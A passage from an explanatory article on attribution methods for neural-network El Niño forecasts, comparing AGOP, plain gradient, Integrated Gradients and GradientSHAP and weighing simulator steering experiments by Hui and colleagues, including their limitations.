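| Method | Sensitivity | Attribution | Robustness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
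| AGOP | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Plain gradient | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The gradient has perfect sensitivity by definition. AGOP's robustness also results partly from its design, since it uses the same averaged products for every input. Sensitivity doesn't depend on the sign, and robustness and coherence don't compare the explanation with the network's response. Only the attribution score measures direction, and it does so for the pattern as a whole.

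Robustness fell sharply as the forecasts got longer. One month ahead, all four methods scored between 0.94 and 1.00, averaged over five convolutional networks. Twelve months ahead, AGOP scored 0.80, but the other three scored between 0.38 and 0.55. By the same rough estimate as for the convection networks, a score of 0.5 would mean that about two-thirds of the signs matched between similar ocean states.

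For the steering experiments, Hui and colleagues took explanations of ten-month forecasts of an extreme El Niño and a strong La Niña. They chose ten starting points from the test data and made nine small changes to the simulator's state over three months. These changes made the ocean match the explanation as strongly as it had before the extreme event. They then let the simulator run for ten months without further changes.

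With AGOP, nine of the ten El Niño runs ended between 4.33 and 4.59 degrees above normal, close to the 4.45 degrees of the original event, and the tenth reached 3.16. The nine completed La Niña runs ended between 1.46 and 1.86 degrees below normal, compared with 2.14 in the original. In a separate test, weakening the AGOP pattern before the two original events made them milder, and weakening it enough reversed them. Strengthening it had little further effect.

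Every completed run with AGOP or the plain gradient moved the index in the intended direction. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP were less consistent, which is expected because their signs describe contributions relative to a baseline.

The samples are small, and the La Niña comparison leaves out runs in which the search for suitable changes failed. All ten runs were complete for GradientSHAP, but only nine for AGOP, eight for the plain gradient and six for Integrated Gradients. The averages therefore cover different starting points, and the missing starting points may have been the hardest. Even without these gaps, eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

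The runs also don't test the sign at each grid point, because the researchers looked for changes that matched the explanation while staying close to the simulator's natural variations. In the simplest case, with a single change to the same variables the network receives, the best choice is the explanation multiplied by the covariances of the inputs, which is the Pattern formula. For the reservoir, where the gradient is (1, −1), this change would raise the pressure sensor's reading and leave the barometer's unchanged, so the run would succeed without testing the barometer's minus sign.

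A comparison that used no neural network supports this caution. Hui and colleagues also steered the simulator towards the average state before the strongest 10 per cent of events. Copying these typical conditions moved the index in the intended direction in every run too, and for La Niña the average cooling was similar to that from AGOP and the plain gradient. The network's explanation still added something, because AGOP produced the most warming in the El Niño runs.

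Success in the simulator also doesn't show that the method would work in the real ocean. The network learned from 10,000 years of the same simulator that the researchers later steered, and its inputs covered most of what determines the simulator's future. A network trained on the real Pacific would have only decades of observations, and important causes could be missing from them. Hui and colleagues suspect that one part of the AGOP pattern, a patch in the southeastern Pacific where a shallower thermocline favours El Niño, may be specific to the Zebiak–Cane model. Making the same changes in a more complete climate model could test this.
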